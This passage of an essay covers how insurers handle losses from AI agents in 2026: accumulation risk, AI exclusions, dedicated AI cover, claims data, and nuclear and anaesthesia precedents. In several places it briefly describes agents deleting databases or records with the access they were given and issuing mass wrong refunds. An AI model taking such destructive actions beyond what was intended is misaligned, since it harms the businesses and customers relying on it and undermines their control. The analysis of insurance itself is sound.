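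Trout and colleagues consider accumulation low or manageable for now, because most developers keep a backup model from another provider and providers fix flaws quickly. A backup model helps when the first one stops working, but switching to it doesn't restore records the first one has already deleted. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes dependence on a few model providers as the clearest new problem that AI poses for insurers. It quotes a broker at Aon who thinks insurers could absorb one very large AI loss but could not readily price a provider's mistake that hit many customers together.

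Insurers can limit accumulation by excluding losses that a model provider caused, but such an exclusion is hard to apply. If an agent deletes a database, the cause might be the model, the customer's instructions or overly broad permissions, and an investigator may have to rerun the agent with and without each part to find out. The exclusion also leaves customers without cover for the failures they are least able to prevent.

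The payout also depends on whether the policy counts repeated losses as one loss or many. Suppose one faulty instruction makes a shop's agent issue 1,000 wrong refunds of $500 each, and the shop has a $10,000 deductible. The insurer pays nothing if each refund counts as a separate loss, but $490,000 if they count as one. The law firm Slaughter and May, in a note by Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, warns that it could be hard to decide whether clauses that combine related claims apply to an AI tool's repeated errors. Billions of dollars once depended on whether the attacks on the two towers of the World Trade Center were one event or two.

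### The market in late 2026

Most insurance for agent losses still comes from policies that don't mention AI. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that such "silent" cover made up over 90% of insurers' exposure to agents in March 2026. Insurers did not price this risk, and customers can't be sure they are covered until they make a claim.

Some insurers are excluding AI from their policies. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording in the United States, filed optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies, which cover harm to other people and their property. The exclusions took effect in January 2026. Their definition of generative AI includes any trained system with the "ability to create content or responses", which seems to include agents. W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have filed their own exclusions, and Trout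 and colleagues report that American regulators have approved over 80% of such forms. The standard wording excludes harm "arising out of" generative AI, which leaves room for argument about how large a part the AI must have played. In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) expects disputes over coverage.

Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), based on interviews with executives and analysts, found in August that cyber insurers were generally clarifying how existing wording applies to AI rather than excluding it. QBE, for example, will cover an ordinary cyber incident even if AI contributed to it. Cases without an attacker are more difficult, because an agent that uses access it was given to delete the wrong records may cause a loss without the security breach that cyber policies usually require. Some in the industry were also discussing exclusions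 for a failure of one model that affects many organisations at once.

Reports from the autumn emphasize exclusions more. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, describes exclusions spreading through general and professional liability policies. Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*, reports a similar warning from Erin Kenneally, whose company aims to sell insurers the evidence they need to price AI. These accounts may largely be compatible with the one from August, because they concern different kinds of policy. But the law firm Fenwick, in *The End of 'Silent AI'?*, warns that insurers are narrowing each kind of policy independently, so a customer may have a loss that none of them covers.

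A few companies sell cover designed for AI. The Insurance Thought Leadership article describes the main ones and how they assess the risk:

| Seller | Basis for cover |
|---|---|
| Munich Re | A warranty, first sold in 2018, that pays if a model falls below an agreed level of performance |
| Armilla | The company's own evaluations, of which it has done more than 500 |
| AIUC | Certification that includes thousands of simulated attacks |
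| Testudo | Records of lawsuits about AI |

Another company, Harbor, raised $10 million in October. According to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading. Harbor just raised $10 million* (2026), it plans to monitor all of a customer's agents, block dangerous actions and cover the remaining risk with its own money. Harbor would have a financial reason to monitor well, but customers would have no independent check on what it found.

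The highest limits on dedicated AI policies are about $50 million. That would be just enough to cover the invented fleet's once-in-a-century loss, which is $45.8 million when the shape parameter is 0.8. But Trout and colleagues think the largest businesses will need limits 10 to 100 times as high. Proeve calls the total premium for dedicated AI liability cover "immaterial". Cyber insurance premiums, by comparison, totaled nearly $15 billion worldwide in 2025.

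Leung and colleagues compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and sorted each combination into covered, excluded, unclear or not addressed. They relied mainly on public material, and counted a threat as covered if an insurer's marketing named it. They acknowledge that this gives an upper limit on cover and can't be used to predict what an insurer would pay.

Claims data would settle some of this, but Xu and colleagues state that no record of closed claims for AI agents exists yet. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026) proposes a way to score the evidence after an AI loss, using public accounts of cases such as PocketOS in place of claims data. It also warns that customers who know the scoring rules may keep only the evidence that favours them.

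Many of the people who describe this market have a stake in it, including the insurers and brokers among Trout's co-authors. Gallagher Re has warned about gaps in existing policies and wrote a report on them in association with MIT and Testudo, according to the Captive.com article *Gallagher Re* (2026). Companies that sell products to fill these gaps benefit from them. The exclusions are public filings that anyone can check, but claims about how much cover businesses need deserve more caution.

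### Whether past losses expire too quickly

Even a good claims record becomes less useful as agents change. Trout and colleagues point out that the length of tasks agents can complete on their own has been doubling about every four months, or eightfold in a year. Claims can take a year or more to reach the people who set prices, and by then customers may be using a different model for different work.

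Giving less weight to older claims keeps an estimate current but leaves less data. Suppose the hypothetical insurer with 40 claims a year halves a claim's weight for every year of its age. Its record would then count as at most about 120 recent claims, no matter how many years it collects data. Under the 1,082-claim standard, its own experience would therefore get at most a third of the weight in the estimate.

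The chance that a particular model misreads an instruction may change with the next release, but the cost of restoring a database or settling a lawsuit changes more slowly. An insurer could therefore use several years of claims to estimate what incidents cost, and recent tests or logs to estimate how often they happen. This works less well if agents get wider access in the meantime.

Nuclear power is the most encouraging precedent for pricing with little data. In the 1970s, insurers estimated that serious incidents would occur about once in 400 reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year), while a government report from the same period estimated once in 20,000. A retrospective study cited by Trout and colleagues found that the insurers' estimate was the right order of magnitude. The insurers sent engineers to inspect the plants, and nuclear insurers have since used safety reports to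 adjust premiums by up to about 40%.

This supports the idea that expert inspection can partly replace claims, but it gives less support to pricing agent risk that way. An estimate with the right order of magnitude can still be wrong by a factor of three, and an insurer that charged a third of the correct premium would soon lose money. Nuclear plants also change slowly, so an inspection remains useful for years. Trout and colleagues estimate that the cycle of developing a technology, deploying it and learning from its use takes about 50 years for nuclear plants and 8 months for agents. Cyber insurance, which covers a faster-changing risk, is a less encouraging precedent, because insurers had to raise prices abruptly after a surge in ransomware in 2020 and 2021.

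In response to rising malpractice premiums in the 1970s, insurers and the American Society of Anesthesiologists set up a project that pools confidential records of settled or dropped claims to find practices that would have prevented the harm. Insurers gave doctors who adopted these practices discounts of 15% to 25%. Anaesthesia deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, and the share of claims that involved death or permanent brain damage fell from 56% to 32%. Trout and colleagues say the project is widely regarded as a major cause, although its exact contribution is hard to isolate because medicine also improved in other ways over those two decades.

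Anaesthesia claims also became less useful for estimating frequency as they aged. If the death rate fell tenfold at a steady pace over 20 years, five-year-old data would have overstated it by a factor of about 1.8. If AI incidents per use fell by 80% in two years, as Trout and colleagues' index might suggest, two-year-old data would overstate the rate by a factor of five. But the anaesthesia project mainly used its claims to learn how patients came to harm, and that knowledge stays useful longer than a rate does. If claims show that agents delete databases when nobody requires confirmation, an insurer can make confirmation a condition of cover, and that condition will probably still make sense after several new models have been released.

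Pooling would also help with frequency. If 27 insurers each had 40 claims from agents this year, together they would have 1,080, almost enough to give the pooled data full weight without waiting for more claims. They would have to record the type of agent, its access and the deductible, or the pooled rate would average over very different risks. American law allows insurers to share claims data, but Trout and colleagues expect many to keep it private, hoping to price better than their competitors. Cyber insurers took until 2021 to form a major data-sharing partnership.
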